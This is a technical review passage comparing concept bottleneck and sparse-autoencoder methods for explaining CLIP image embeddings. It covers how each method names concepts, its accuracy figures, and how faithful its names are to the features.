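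CLIP alone would give "dog", "puppy" and "canine" similar scores on the same photograph, but the L1 penalty discourages using all three in this sum. Negative weights are banned because they would be hard for readers to interpret. It is hard to imagine the opposite of a tiger, for example, and CLIP doesn't place even real antonyms in opposite directions. Their average cosine similarity was 0.14 after centering. Yamaguchi and colleagues do allow negative weights, and the leading concept for one photograph of a West Highland white terrier was "NOT maltese dog terrier".

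The approach assumes that embeddings combine by addition, which is a fair approximation at best. Bhalla and colleagues tested this by placing two ImageNet pictures in opposite corners of a blank canvas and fitting the canvas's embedding as a weighted sum of the two originals. The weights averaged 0.48 and 0.45, close to a plain average. But the cosine similarity between the sum and the real embedding was 0.76, which leaves about 42% of the squared length unexplained.

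With 20 to 35 words per image, the rebuilt embeddings classified scenes almost as well as CLIP's own (66% against 67% on the SUN397 dataset) but did worse on the object photographs of VOC 2007 (83% against 92%). In a user study with twenty ImageNet images, people found SpLiCE's explanations more relevant to the image and more informative than those of the label-free CBM. The models had classified all twenty images correctly, so the study doesn't show whether the explanations help with errors.

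*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* classes SpLiCE as a way to interpret embeddings rather than as a classifier. But Bhalla and colleagues trained linear classifiers on its word weights and edited those classifiers as one would edit a CBM. One classifier, trained to separate land birds from water birds, had learned to rely on the background and correctly classified only 48% of water birds on land. After they removed "bamboo", "forest", "hiking", "rainforest" and every two-word term containing "forest", this rose to 60%, while accuracy for land birds on land fell only from 98% to 97%. To make this edit, they only had to find the forest-related words on the list, whereas with an SAE they would first have had to find the forest features and trust their names.

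### The vision-to-concept tokenizer

In *V2C-CBM* (AAAI 2025), He, Zhu and colleagues start with everyday English words and use images to decide which to keep, without training an SAE or querying a language model. Like Rao and colleagues, they object that language models propose things photographs can't show, and they add that many of the proposed phrases are wordy.

The vocabulary begins with common adjectives and nouns. A program combines them into pairs such as "red apple" and longer phrases such as "made of white fur", and removes any phrase that contains a class name. It draws 200,000 images from ImageNet without their labels and selects those whose CLIP embeddings are closest to each class name. The program then compares the phrases with these images and with cropped and rotated copies, and counts how often each phrase is among an image's five closest. It keeps the 500 most frequent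 phrases, which removes any that CLIP never matches to an image.

The tokenizer is a lookup that takes an image with embedding $a$ and returns the phrases $c$ with the smallest distance $\lVert a - T(c) \rVert_2^2$. For vectors of length 1, this distance equals $2 - 2\cos(a, T(c))$, so the closest phrases have the highest cosine similarity. This is nearest-word naming applied to whole images instead of dictionary vectors. He and colleagues run it on the labeled training images of each class, and the most frequent phrases become that class's part of the bottleneck.

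The concept scores are plain cosine similarities $A$, and the class scores are

$$\hat{y} = A \cdot \mathrm{softmax}(W)^{\top}$$

where softmax turns the learned weights $W$ of each class into positive numbers that add up to 1. A class score is thus a weighted average of similarities, and no concept can count against a class.

Using the CLIP network ViT-L/14, this model reached 84.1% on ImageNet, compared with 83.6% for DN-CBM and 84.0% for LaBo, a CBM with GPT-3 concepts. Averaged over all the datasets that He and colleagues tested, their model scored 85.6% and LaBo 85.2%. But with a single labeled image per class, LaBo scored 63.0% and their model 57.8%. A language model already has information about what a class usually looks like, which the tokenizer has to learn from the images it gets.

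The filter is meant to remove concepts that cannot be seen, but some get through. For the brambling, a small finch, the three most frequent concepts were "black head", "brown back" and "common bird", and for another class the top two were "hot bowl" and "hot dishes". The first two describe the brambling well, but a photograph doesn't show whether a bird is common, and it shows heat only indirectly. As in the label-free CBM, the filter tests whether CLIP responds to a phrase, and CLIP also responds to phrases that are only associated with what the image shows.

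### GRACE: keeping the relations between images

Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues (2026) present GRACE, the most recent of these methods, in *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings*. They object that SAEs leave interpretability to the explanation phase, when someone has to describe the finished features, and that the resulting labels can be too simple or too broad. They cite earlier research for this but don't test it themselves. Still, the objection applies to DN-CBM, because nothing in its training discourages overly broad names. GRACE, by contrast, has to rebuild each embedding from named words during training.

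They also criticize SpLiCE for two reasons. It solves a separate problem for every image, so nothing ensures that it describes similar images in similar ways. It also tries to match image embeddings exactly with sums of word embeddings, which the modality gap makes impossible.

GRACE begins with the cosine similarity $\alpha_j$ between the image embedding $a$ and each word. Because a vocabulary contains many synonyms, a large number of words get positive similarities. A small neural network $H$ therefore reads the image embedding and outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each word, a gate that multiplies the word's similarity. The weights and the reconstruction are

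$$w = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{\alpha \odot H(a)}{\tau}\right), \qquad \tilde{a} = Q\,C\,w$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, $\tau$ is 0.05 and the columns of $C$ are the word embeddings. If a word has a similarity of 0.3 and a fully open gate, it gets about 400 times the weight of a word whose gate is closed. The gates do reduce repetition. Among the 25 strongest words for an ImageNet class, the median number of distinct groups of related words was 16 with the gates and 9 without them.

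The learned matrix $Q$ moves the word embeddings into the region of the image embeddings. It must stay orthogonal, so it can rotate the whole set of words without changing the angle between any two of them, such as "cat" and "dog".

Training doesn't require $\tilde{a}$ to equal $a$. For a batch of images, with all embeddings scaled to length 1, it minimizes

$$\sum_i -\log \frac{\exp(\tilde{a}_i \cdot a_i/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(\tilde{a}_i \cdot a_k/\tau)} \; + \; \sum_{i,k} \left(\tilde{a}_i \cdot \tilde{a}_k - a_i \cdot a_k\right)^2$$

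The first term is CLIP's loss with reconstructions in place of captions, which is low when each reconstruction is closer to its own image than to other images. The second is low when any two reconstructions are as similar to each other as the two original embeddings are. Two more terms favor using few words and giving similar weights to images of the same category. On ImageNet the categories are the class labels, so GRACE uses label information there that SpLiCE does not.

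Peirone and colleagues first tested whether the word weights match human judgments. In ConVisBench, annotators rated how similar 610 pairs of videos are in aspects such as action and location. GRACE's weights had an average rank correlation of 0.563 with the ratings, compared with 0.509 for SpLiCE's, which is the 10.6% improvement reported in the paper's summary. The original embeddings, compared through the videos' captions, reached 0.517. GRACE outperformed SpLiCE most on location and main subjects, but SpLiCE was better on main objects.

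The other tests replace the original embeddings with the rebuilt ones. "Agreement" below, which Peirone and colleagues call faithfulness, is how well the rebuilt embeddings preserve the original predictions. EXPLAIN-R is an earlier method that finds its concepts in captions written by a separate model. EgoMCQ asks which of five video clips fits a description, and the accuracy shown is for questions whose clips come from different videos.

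| Test | Original | SpLiCE | EXPLAIN-R | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EgoMCQ, accuracy (%) | 84.88 | 79.04 | 76.17 | 81.35 |
| EgoMCQ, agreement (%) | | 70.36 | 63.70 | 77.86 |
| ImageNet, accuracy (%) | 61.92 | 42.91 | 50.77 | 48.04 |
| ImageNet, agreement (%) | | 51.33 | 50.19 | 60.15 |
| Food101, accuracy (%) | 80.88 | not given | 45.86 | 62.67 |
| Food101, agreement (%) | | 51.80 | 45.81 | 66.83 |

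GRACE has the highest agreement throughout, but EXPLAIN-R is more accurate on ImageNet. When Peirone and colleagues gave EXPLAIN-R CLIP's own word similarities instead of captions, it beat GRACE on ImageNet in both accuracy (52.51%) and agreement (67.72%), though not on Food101. All of these methods lose a lot of information. On ImageNet, GRACE's reconstructions change about 40% of predictions.

GRACE also works with a list from a language model, so the quality of a word list apparently doesn't depend much on who or what wrote it. Peirone and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 for concepts likely to appear in videos of human activities and got 414. With these, the correlation on ConVisBench was 0.523, slightly better than the 0.510 from 700 concepts based on human captions, but worse than the 0.563 from a list of 2,139.

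The most instructive experiment compares versions of the mapping $Q$. Without a mapping, the correlation with human ratings was 0.539 and agreement with the model on EgoMCQ was 67.08%. An unrestricted linear map raised agreement to 79.94% but lowered the correlation to 0.483. The orthogonal map was in between, at 0.510 and 77.86%. So the more freedom the method has to move the words, the better it reproduces the model and the less its weights match what people notice.

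### What a fixed vocabulary misses

Those who prefer to discover features first reply that a list of words covers only what its words can express, and CLIP may represent more. SpLiCE did poorly on ImageNet partly because many of the classes are species, such as the red-breasted merganser, that one or two common words cannot describe. Accuracy rose considerably when Bhalla and colleagues added the class names. A user can easily repair a gap like this, but only if they know about it. An SAE might have a feature for mergansers even if no one had thought of them.

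SpLiCE's reconstructions were often no closer to the original embedding, by cosine similarity, than those from a dictionary of random vectors. Bhalla and colleagues think the missing part is meaningless noise, since classification still works well. They may be right, but this classification compares images with class names, so it mainly tests the part of the embedding that words capture. The reconstructions would also lose visual information that has no common word, and that loss would hardly affect the test results.

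Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, ran into the problem when they used SpLiCE to erase concepts from the embeddings of VGG19, an older image classifier. Rebuilding the embedding often changed the prediction before they had erased anything, and they stopped using SpLiCE for that network. The test was hard because it used only 200 concepts and required translating embeddings from VGG19's space to CLIP's and back.

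When the right word is missing, the fit turns to other words. Suppose, with invented numbers in two dimensions, that a merganser's centered embedding is (0.8, 0.6), and that the vocabulary contains "duck" at (1, 0) and "mohawk" at (0, 1). For perpendicular words like these, SpLiCE's weight is the similarity minus λ, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.25 the result is

$$w_{\text{duck}} = 0.8 - 0.25 = 0.55, \qquad w_{\text{mohawk}} = 0.6 - 0.25 = 0.35$$

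If we add "merganser" at (0.8, 0.6), it gets a weight of 0.75 and the weights of the other two words drop to zero. "Mohawk" was included only because it brought the weighted sum closer to the target vector. A reader might or might not take it to mean the bird's crest.

Real decompositions contain such words. SpLiCE describes curly-coated retrievers as "poodle", "retriever dog" and "black dog". Bhalla and colleagues consider this a perfect description. It is a good comparison, but there is no poodle in the picture. For photographs of people in kimonos, the seventh most common concept was "doll", although none of the images showed a doll. GRACE's strongest word for rickshaws was "tokyo", and its top words for cassette players and oscilloscopes included "casio g", apparently after the watch brand. DN-CBM's "toaster" for a junkyard is a similar oddity. Each word in these decompositions correctly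 names its own text embedding, but its weight does not reliably indicate whether the image shows what the word names.

Training can make a score match its word even less well. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) starts with CLIP similarities as scores, then adjusts them through reconstruction to match the image encoder's activations. This makes the scores more faithful to the model, but the original similarity was the reason for using each word, and the word stays the same when the score changes.

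A fixed vocabulary doesn't prevent information leakage either. He and colleagues removed every word that can describe food from their vocabulary and trained the model on Food101, a dataset of photographs of 101 dishes. Accuracy with all the labeled images fell only from 92.8% to 86.3%. Some of the remaining words may legitimately describe a plate or a table, but that can hardly explain how the model tells 101 dishes apart so well. Most of the accuracy must come from small differences in the scores of words that have nothing to do with food.

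## The case for discovering concepts but testing and retraining their names

Some researchers want to discover concepts in the network without trusting the names a lookup gives them. They take features from an SAE, treat each name as a guess, and either test the guess or train a new concept score to fit it. They hope to combine the main strengths of DN-CBM and a word list, so that concepts come from the network and their scores start with a known meaning.

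### A name is only a hypothesis

De Santis and colleagues regard a concept name as a hypothesis about what an SAE feature does, and such hypotheses are often hard to check. They therefore advise against DN-CBM's approach of using the SAE's hidden layer as the bottleneck when the main aim is interpretability.

Nearest-word naming uses no images, so it cannot test a name. The ten images that activate a feature most offer some evidence, but they are only its clearest cases and reveal little about the other images that activate it. In the SAE that De Santis and colleagues trained for ImageNet, about 39 of 8,192 features are active on an average image, so an average feature is active on roughly 6,000 of the 1.3 million training images.

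De Santis and colleagues' comparison of explanations shows how badly names can fail. For a photograph of a great grey shrike, a gray bird with a black eye mask, DN-CBM predicted the wrong species, and its leading concepts were "colors", "kramer", "field", "beige" and "flea". It classified a melanoma correctly, but with "magnesium" and "ted" as the leading concepts. M-CBM, their own method, recognized the shrike from "black mask across eyes" and "gray body with white underparts". They picked the examples, and they made every model rely on about five concepts per class score, which puts an SAE trained on general web pictures at a disadvantage, but a name like "ted" still can't be checked against a picture of a skin lesion.

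### Training a new layer on the names

A mechanistic concept bottleneck model (M-CBM) starts from an ordinary classifier that already performs the task. De Santis and colleagues built versions for ImageNet, CUB (the bird photographs that Koh and colleagues used) and ISIC 2018, a set of skin lesion images in seven classes. They trained an SAE on the activations of each classifier's own backbone. These backbones have no text encoder, so nearest-word naming isn't possible.

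De Santis and colleagues prune the SAE by counting the training images that activate each feature and removing features below a cutoff. To choose the cutoff, they replace the backbone's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measure how much worse the original classifier gets. Write $L(a)$ for its loss on the original activations, $L(\hat{a})$ for its loss on the reconstructions and $L(0)$ for its loss when every activation is zero. The recovered loss is

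$$1 - \frac{L(\hat{a}) - L(a)}{L(0) - L(a)}$$

Recovered loss equals 1 if the reconstructions work as well as the originals and 0 if they work no better than replacing the originals with zeros. The cutoff may lower it by at most about 0.01. On ImageNet, the remaining features still scored 0.976.

GPT-4.1, a multimodal model from OpenAI, then names each remaining feature. It receives the 10 images that activate the feature most, with the relevant regions highlighted, and 10 images that don't activate it. Half of the non-activating images are random and half are the ones most similar to the activating images, which pushes GPT-4.1 toward a name that captures fine differences. The prompt forbids class names, and the program tries again if GPT-4.1 uses one.

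Some features end up with almost the same name. The program puts each name in a sentence that gives the dataset's subject, embeds that sentence, and merges names whose embeddings have a cosine similarity above 0.98.

Next, GPT-4.1 labels each concept as present or absent in about 1,000 images. The program selects up to 500 images that activate the feature from among the strongest activations, so images that activate a common feature only weakly never get a label. It adds an equal number that don't activate the feature, and again half of those resemble the activating images. It spreads both groups across the classes so that a concept doesn't simply stand for one class. GPT-4.1 receives the images in grids of 25, together with the concept's name and a second grid of the 25 images that activate the feature most.

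Finally, a new linear layer learns to predict these labels from the backbone's activations. On ImageNet, more than 99.9% of the possible pairs of image and concept have no label, and the loss leaves them out. Write $z_{ik}$ for the label of concept $k$ on image $i$ (1 for present, 0 for absent), $\hat{z}_{ik}$ for the predicted probability and Ω for the set of pairs that have labels. Training minimizes

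$$\frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(i,k)\in\Omega} \mathrm{BCE}\left(\hat{z}_{ik}, z_{ik}\right)$$

where BCE is cross-entropy for yes-or-no predictions. A sparse linear classifier then predicts the class from the new concept scores, as in the label-free CBM. The SAE plays no part in the finished model.

Naming costs about $0.02 per concept and annotation about $0.14. The last row of the table gives their sum multiplied by the number of concepts. The true cost is slightly higher because GPT-4.1 names features before the program merges them.

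| | CUB | ISIC 2018 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone outputs | 512 | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| SAE features | 512 | 512 | 8,192 |
| Features active on an average image | 7.7 | 17.1 | 39.2 |
| Concepts after pruning and merging | 278 | 73 | 2,648 |
| Approximate cost of naming and annotation | $44 | $12 | $424 |

These sums are small compared with paying people for 2.6 million labels. But annotation takes about two minutes per concept, and De Santis and colleagues limited their SAEs to at most four features per backbone output to reduce the work. They also found no SAE settings that suited every dataset, so someone has to inspect the features before paying for labels.

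The new scores allow the kind of correction that Koh and colleagues intended. M-CBM misclassified one skin lesion as a basal cell carcinoma because it wrongly detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests". Setting that concept's score to zero corrected the prediction.

### How good the labels are

This approach depends on the accuracy of GPT-4.1's labels, which De Santis and colleagues tested on 293 bird attributes that people had already labeled in CUB. Given only the attribute's name, GPT-4.1 agreed with the human labels 65.91% of the time. Agreement rose to 69.46% with a grid of reference images, and to 74.00% when GPT-4.1 saw the images to be labeled one at a time. Many of the human labels are wrong because each came from a single untrained worker, so GPT-4.1's real accuracy may be higher. Labeling images one at a time would have raised the cost of annotating ImageNet from $370 to $9,250.

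De Santis and colleagues also tested whether changing the reference images would make GPT-4.1 confuse two concepts. They replaced 5 of the 25 images with ones that lacked the original concept but showed a different one. GPT-4.1 then wrongly marked the original concept as present in 23.2% of new images that showed only the other concept, compared with 19.8% of ordinary images without the original concept. The difference was not statistically significant.

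They take this as good news because a few stray reference images won't spoil the labels. But it also suggests that GPT-4.1 relies mainly on the name, so if the name is wrong, the reference images may do little to make the labels match what the feature responds to. Some names for mole concepts wrongly referred to skin tone, probably because GPT-4.1 over-interpreted the highlighting around the mole.

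### Using discovered features as a source of words

*Concepts from Representations* presents another repair, PCBM-ReD, which also uses SAE features to find concepts and then discards the features. It trains an SAE on CLIP embeddings of the images in each dataset. For each feature, the vision-language model Llama-3.2-11B-Vision describes the top 20 images without naming their class. The language model DeepSeek-V3 then proposes 10 phrases based on the descriptions and scores each from 1 to 10 for relevance to the task. PCBM-ReD keeps the phrases that score above 6. In a bird example, "white bellies" scored 8 and "aquatic environment" scored 3.

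The scoring is meant to remove phrases for things a photograph can't show, but the prompt also discourages "shortcuts" such as unrelated backgrounds. The filter therefore favors features an expert would cite, whether or not the classifier uses them. If CLIP's embedding of a duck encodes a lot about water, a classifier may well use that information, and a bottleneck without words for water would hide this.

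A greedy search then chooses the final list. At each step it adds the phrase that most improves the reconstruction of image embeddings as sums of phrase embeddings, and it skips any phrase whose embedding is already a combination of those chosen. With $a$ for the image embedding and $T(v_j)$ for the embedding of phrase $j$, PCBM-ReD writes each image as

$$a = \sum_j w_j\, T(v_j) + \epsilon$$

and discards the remainder ε. The weights $w_j$ are the concept scores. To find them, the program picks the phrase that best matches the part of the embedding not yet explained, refits all the weights, and repeats. A linear classifier with one vector $\omega_k$ per class reads the rebuilt embedding, so phrase $j$ contributes $w_j\,(\omega_k \cdot T(v_j))$ to the score of class $k$. This closely resembles SpLiCE, except that the vocabulary comes from SAE features instead of web captions.

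PCBM-ReD is nearly as accurate as a linear classifier on CLIP's image features. *Concepts from Representations* reports that PCBM-ReD's accuracy averages 86.97% across 11 datasets, compared with 87.38% for the linear classifier and 85.72% for LaBo, the CBM with GPT-3 concepts. With the smaller ResNet-50 version of CLIP, PCBM-ReD averaged 76.88% on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CUB, while DN-CBM averaged 74.49%.

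The accuracy is weak evidence for the concepts, however, because the decomposition is hardly sparse. The search for the best number of phrases per image started at 650. Embeddings from ViT-L/14, the CLIP network behind the main results, have only 768 dimensions, so 650 independent phrases can rebuild most of any embedding, whatever the phrases mean. The rebuilt embeddings behaved almost exactly like the originals, so a classifier trained on them will do about as well as one trained on the originals. When CLIP classified images by comparing them with class names, average accuracy was 69.73% with the rebuilt embeddings and 69.69% with the originals.

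Experiments with shorter concept lists are more informative. Accuracy on three datasets nearly leveled off at 300 concepts. Under the same selection procedure, the discovered phrases did better than phrases from a language model or a dictionary of word meanings. Phrases extracted from a different image encoder did worse. Both comparisons support looking at what the encoder represents before choosing words.

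In a user study, 39 volunteers rated the leading concepts for correctly classified images. They found PCBM-ReD's concepts easier to see in a picture, truer to the image and more clearly connected with the class than LaBo's. LaBo did better on food, perhaps because it is hard to describe a cooked dish without naming it. But the volunteers saw only a few leading phrases, while the prediction used hundreds. Even a leading phrase can be odd. The top phrase for one Tibetan terrier was "a dark brown creature with black and white stripes".

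### Removing poor features and adding requested ones

Both methods described so far replace the SAE's activations with new scores. Kulkarni's concept bottleneck sparse autoencoder (CB-SAE, CVPR 2026) keeps many of the original activations. It removes the features that are hardest to interpret or use and adds units for concepts the user requests. CB-SAE is a tool for controlling models that take CLIP's output, such as LLaVA, which answers questions about images. Kulkarni did not test it as an image classifier.

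The method starts from an SAE with 65,536 features, trained on an inner layer of CLIP. CLIP-Dissect names each feature by comparing its activations across many images with CLIP's similarity scores for each word on the same images. The best-matching word becomes the name, and how closely it matches becomes the feature's interpretability score. To measure steerability, Kulkarni gives LLaVA a blank white image, sets one feature to a high value, and asks for a one-word description. The steerability score is the similarity between LLaVA's answer and the feature's name. Turning up a feature named "bread" produced the answer "bread", but turning up one named "race" produced "truth".

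Only 18.84% of the features scored above average on both measures, but a cutoff at the average excludes many features by design. When Kulkarni instead required features to be more steerable than CLIP's ordinary neurons, the share rose to 29.14%.

The names covered 96.3% of a list of 1,197 visual concepts, but only 28.0% of a list of 20,000 common English words, which is much like the list DN-CBM uses. A word can be missing even when a feature represents its concept, because each feature gets only one name and a near-synonym may have matched slightly better. Someone searching for that word still won't find it.

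CB-SAE ranks the features by the sum of their two scores, keeps the best 30,000 and adds roughly 2,200 units for requested concepts that the kept features don't cover. The reconstruction becomes

$$\hat{a} = \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{kept}} z_j\, p_j + \sum_{k\,\in\,\text{top 5}} c_k\, q_k + b$$

where $a$ is now the inner activation, $c_k$ is the score of requested concept $k$, $q_k$ is its dictionary vector and $b$ is a constant. Only the five highest concept scores enter the sum. The kept features stay fixed while the new units learn. Training rewards them for rebuilding the activation, for scores that follow CLIP's own similarity scores for the requested word, and for scores that stay the same when the encoder reads the rebuilt activation again. It needs no human labels.

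On average, interpretability improved by 32.1% and steerability by 14.5% across two versions of LLaVA and an image generator. The breakdown for one LLaVA model shows where the gains come from:

| Units | Interpretability | Steerability |
|---|---|---|
| Original SAE | 0.154 | 0.198 |
| Removed features | 0.084 | 0.144 |
| Kept features | 0.238 | 0.263 |
| Units for requested concepts | 0.323 | 0.231 |
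| Complete CB-SAE | 0.244 | 0.261 |
| Requested concepts only, no SAE | 0.308 | 0.238 |

Nearly all the improvement comes from deleting features. The kept features did not change, and their average score is higher than the original average because Kulkarni selected them for high scores. The new units have the best interpretability score, but their training target resembles the test, since both use a CLIP model to judge which images match a word. On that score, a bottleneck made only of requested concepts beats CB-SAE. Steerability is a reason to keep discovered features, but it depends heavily on the model being steered. Across the 1,329 concepts shared by LLaVA's CB-SAE and the image generator's, the two sets of steerability scores had a correlation of only 0.06.

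Deleting features also loses information. Removing a single feature that scored low on both measures raised the reconstruction error about four times as much as removing one that scored high on both, so the least interpretable features carry a good deal of what the SAE captures about an image. The new units help to replace this information, and CLIP's ImageNet accuracy with the rebuilt activations fell only from 74.07% to 73.78%. Some of the replaced information probably now passes through units whose names don't describe it, which would be another form of information leakage.

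### Testing names by experiment

Testing thousands of names carefully takes a lot of work, so it helps to have fewer. *AnyBottle*, an October 2026 paper co-written by Rao, starts with 8,192 SAE features and keeps only those that help to imitate a black-box classifier, called the teacher. Each feature describes small patches of an image, and its score for the whole image is its highest activation on any patch.

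Selection proceeds in rounds. The program fits the features chosen so far to the teacher's outputs by least squares and records the remaining error $R$, with one row per image and one column per class. It takes the 200 images with the largest errors, finds patches that the teacher relies on but the current features miss, and makes a shortlist of features active there. It then adds the feature with the highest value of

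$$s_j = \frac{\lVert c_j^{\top} R \rVert_2}{\lVert c_j \rVert_2}$$

where $c_j$ lists the activations of feature $j$ on all the images. This value is high if the feature's activations follow the errors that remain. On Imagenette, an easy subset of ImageNet with ten classes, one round added a feature for toothed chains, which helped with chainsaws, and another added one for small spheres, which helped with golf balls.

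The procedure kept 34 features on Imagenette, 37 for ten dog breeds and 447 for skin lesions. On six image datasets, accuracy ranged from 2.2 percentage points below the teacher's to 1.1 above it. When the program added features at random, it needed 231 on average rather than 145, and accuracy was 2.1 points below the teacher's rather than 0.4.

After the features are discovered, an automated agent running on the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B names them. It looks at a feature's top images, proposes a name, and tests it by generating or editing images and measuring the feature's activation. For example, it can recolor a dog or crop the picture to the ears and see whether the feature stays active. These tests can show that a name is wrong. The agent has up to 25 rounds before it must give an answer.

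The agent still makes mistakes. It called one Imagenette feature "gas-station fuel nozzle / car fuel-filler inlet", although several of the top images probably show a chainsaw handle. *AnyBottle* recommends that people check the names and lists verifying them as an open problem.

### What a new score gains and loses

The methods differ most in what happens when a name is wrong:

| Method | Concept score in the finished model | Effect of a wrong name |
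|---|---|---|
| DN-CBM | SAE activation | The explanation misleads, but the prediction stays the same |
| *AnyBottle* | Rescaled SAE activation | The same, unless the agent or a person catches the mistake |
| CB-SAE | SAE activation for kept features, a trained score for requested concepts | A kept feature misleads, and its wrong name can make a requested concept look covered |
| PCBM-ReD | Weight of a phrase in the rebuilt embedding | The list gets a phrase that doesn't describe the feature |
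| M-CBM | Trained score based on GPT-4.1's labels | The new layer learns the wrong concept, and the original feature may disappear |

M-CBM would improve on the earlier example, in which a feature named "skiing" is active on snowy landscapes. GPT-4.1 would label skiing as "absent" from images of empty snowfields, and the new layer would learn to tell skiers from snow. A mountain hut in an empty snowfield would no longer get a high score for "skiing", so the score would be more faithful to its name.

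But the original classifier used snow to recognize the hut. Unless another feature is named "snow", the new bottleneck may have no concept for it, and a reader wouldn't learn that the original classifier relied on it. De Santis and colleagues therefore describe M-CBMs as interpretable approximations of black-box models. An M-CBM's explanation shows exactly how its own concept scores add up to a prediction, but the original classifier may have reached the same answer for different reasons.

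Training on labels doesn't guarantee that the layer learns the named concept either. For example, a network trained on human labels could get "black wings" right from a crow's beak. De Santis and colleagues concede that the step from image to concept score remains a black box, and that nobody has a systematic way to tell whether a concept was learned as intended. When they repeated the procedure on CUB with random phrases such as "bird pizza" instead of real names, the model still did far better than chance, so information leakage is still possible after retraining.

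The other drawback is that the method again depends on a language model. When De Santis and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with InternVL3.5, an open model, the names became more generic and more of them merged. The number of concepts fell from 278 to 195 on CUB and from 2,648 to 1,768 on ImageNet, where accuracy dropped by 15 percentage points in the strictest setting. As with the label-free CBM, changing the language model changes the concepts themselves. The dependence is milder, though, because GPT-4.1 describes images that the network itself has grouped. De Santis and colleagues expect stronger models to produce better labels.

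M-CBM's labels could also help show how often retraining is necessary. About half of the labeled images for each concept activate the original feature. The share of these that GPT-4.1 marks as "present" would indicate how well the name fitted the feature before retraining, at least for strong activations and by GPT-4.1's judgment. De Santis and colleagues use the labels only to train and evaluate the new layer.

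## How accurately the nearest word names a feature

DN-CBM uses its features as the SAE found them, so its explanations are only as good as the names the lookup gives them. Rao and colleagues surveyed people about the names, compared the features with human labels, and varied the vocabulary to see how the names changed. Their results are encouraging but limited, and a later replication was less favorable.

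### The user study

Rao and colleagues circulated a survey internally and received 22 responses. It covered 15 features of the SAE for CLIP's ResNet-50 and, as a baseline, 9 neurons (single coordinates of the same network's embedding). For each feature or neuron, respondents saw its name and the twelve images that activated it most, four each from ImageNet, Places365 and CC3M. They rated from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree") whether the images share an understandable concept and whether the name describes that concept accurately. Anyone who saw no common concept could answer "not applicable" to the second question.

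The survey began by showing respondents how to rate two examples. For images of yellow things with the name "yellow", they were told to give high scores on both questions. For images with no clear connection and the name "specified", they were told to give a low score on the first question and answer "not applicable" on the second.

Rao and colleagues sorted all 8,192 features by alignment, the cosine similarity between a feature's dictionary vector and the embedding of its name. They drew five at random from the 2,000 with the highest alignment, five from the 4,192 in the middle, and five from the 2,000 with the lowest. Sampling all three groups matters because the lookup always returns a word, however distant, so a sample of only the closest matches would hide the bad names. CLIP-Dissect named the neurons from the same vocabulary, and the researchers drew three neurons each from groups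 with high, middle and low scores on CLIP-Dissect's own similarity measure.

The paper's plots show that the images for SAE features had more in common than the images for neurons, and that the features' names were generally more accurate. For both features and neurons, the images had less in common when alignment was lower. The features with the lowest alignment did poorly, and Rao and colleagues conclude that some of them don't correspond to any concept people would recognize. Other features had consistent images but the wrong name.

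The link with alignment is probably the most useful finding, because a program can compute every feature's alignment without human ratings. It could show the value next to each name, or leave the name out when the value is low. Rao and colleagues take the link to suggest that a larger vocabulary would greatly improve the names. That can only be true of features whose images share something, because no word will fit images that have nothing in common.

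Fifteen features are far too few to estimate what share of the names are right. With 22 respondents there were up to 330 answers to each question, but extra respondents only make the verdict on those 15 features more reliable. Suppose all five features from the best-aligned group had perfect names. If only 55% of the 2,000 features in that group were well named, five random draws would still all be good about one time in twenty, since

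$$0.55^5 \approx 0.05$$

So even with a perfect result, nearly half the names in the best group could be wrong. The survey is better at showing a large difference between groups, and Rao and colleagues mainly use it for that.

Another problem with the comparison with neurons is that it changes two things at once. The SAE features got their names from the nearest word embedding and the neurons got theirs from CLIP-Dissect, so the better scores could come from better units, better naming, or both. Comparing the naming methods would require naming the same features both ways.

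The questions were also rather lenient. Respondents saw only the highest-scoring images, as did the crowd workers who rated the label-free CBM's concepts. Showing the name beside the images also encourages people to accept it. One name in the survey was "window", and it's easy to find a window in pictures of rooms and buildings, whatever the feature responds to. A stricter test would ask people to choose between several names or to write their own.

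### A comparison with human labels

Rao and colleagues also ran a small test on SUN Attributes, a collection of scene photographs that people have labeled with 102 attributes. They used the attributes as the vocabulary, so each SAE feature got the name of the closest attribute. They dropped features that never activated or whose alignment was too low, and merged features with the same name, using the highest activation among them as the score. They then used held-out images to choose a threshold for each attribute, and counted the attribute as present when its score was above that threshold.

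This gives a list of predicted attributes for each image, which the researchers compared with the human labels by the Jaccard index:

$$J = \frac{\text{TP}}{\text{TP} + \text{FN} + \text{FP}}$$

TP is the number of attributes on both lists, FN the number only in the human labels, and FP the number only in the method's predictions. The index is 100% if the lists are identical and 0% if they share nothing. It ignores attributes missing from both lists. Most of the 102 attributes are absent from any one photograph, so counting shared absences as matches would give a high score to a method that predicted almost nothing.

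The SAE features scored 18.3% on average across the images. Rao and colleagues' baseline, which skipped the SAE and used each image's CLIP similarity to the attribute words, scored 22.0%. If an image has ten attributes and a method predicts ten, getting three right gives an index of 3/17, or about 18%, and getting four right gives 4/16, or 25%. In this example, the gap between the two methods is about half an attribute per image.

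The baseline works like a model built on a word list, so this small test is evidence for choosing the words first, at least for someone who already knows which attributes matter. Rao and colleagues note that they didn't optimize their SAE to learn concepts specific to this dataset. They also cite a result of 15.7% for CDM, another concept bottleneck model built on CLIP, in a similar setting.

But the test measures more than the accuracy of the names. An SAE feature could miss an attribute because its name is wrong, because the encoder activates it on the wrong images, or because the SAE never learned a feature for that attribute. The baseline, CLIP's own word similarities, also agrees poorly with the labels, which suggests that much of the error doesn't come from the SAE. DN-CBM also normally chooses from 20,000 words, so its usual names differ from those in this test.

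Still, unlike the survey, the test counts attributes that people see and the method misses. A score that is faithful to its name must avoid these misses as well as false detections, and by that stricter standard the features did much worse than their top images would suggest.

### Adding and removing words

Some wrong names may come from the vocabulary, which contains only single words. To look into this, Rao and colleagues picked pairs of features that had the same name but responded to visibly different things. When they added "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge" to the vocabulary, two features that had both been named "bridges" each got the phrase that matched its images. Two features named "tree" likewise became "christmas tree" and "tree in field".

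The dictionary vectors must therefore have differed in a way that the shared word hid. With the original vocabulary, an explanation could list "bridges" twice with different contributions, and the reader couldn't tell that one referred to arches and the other to cables.

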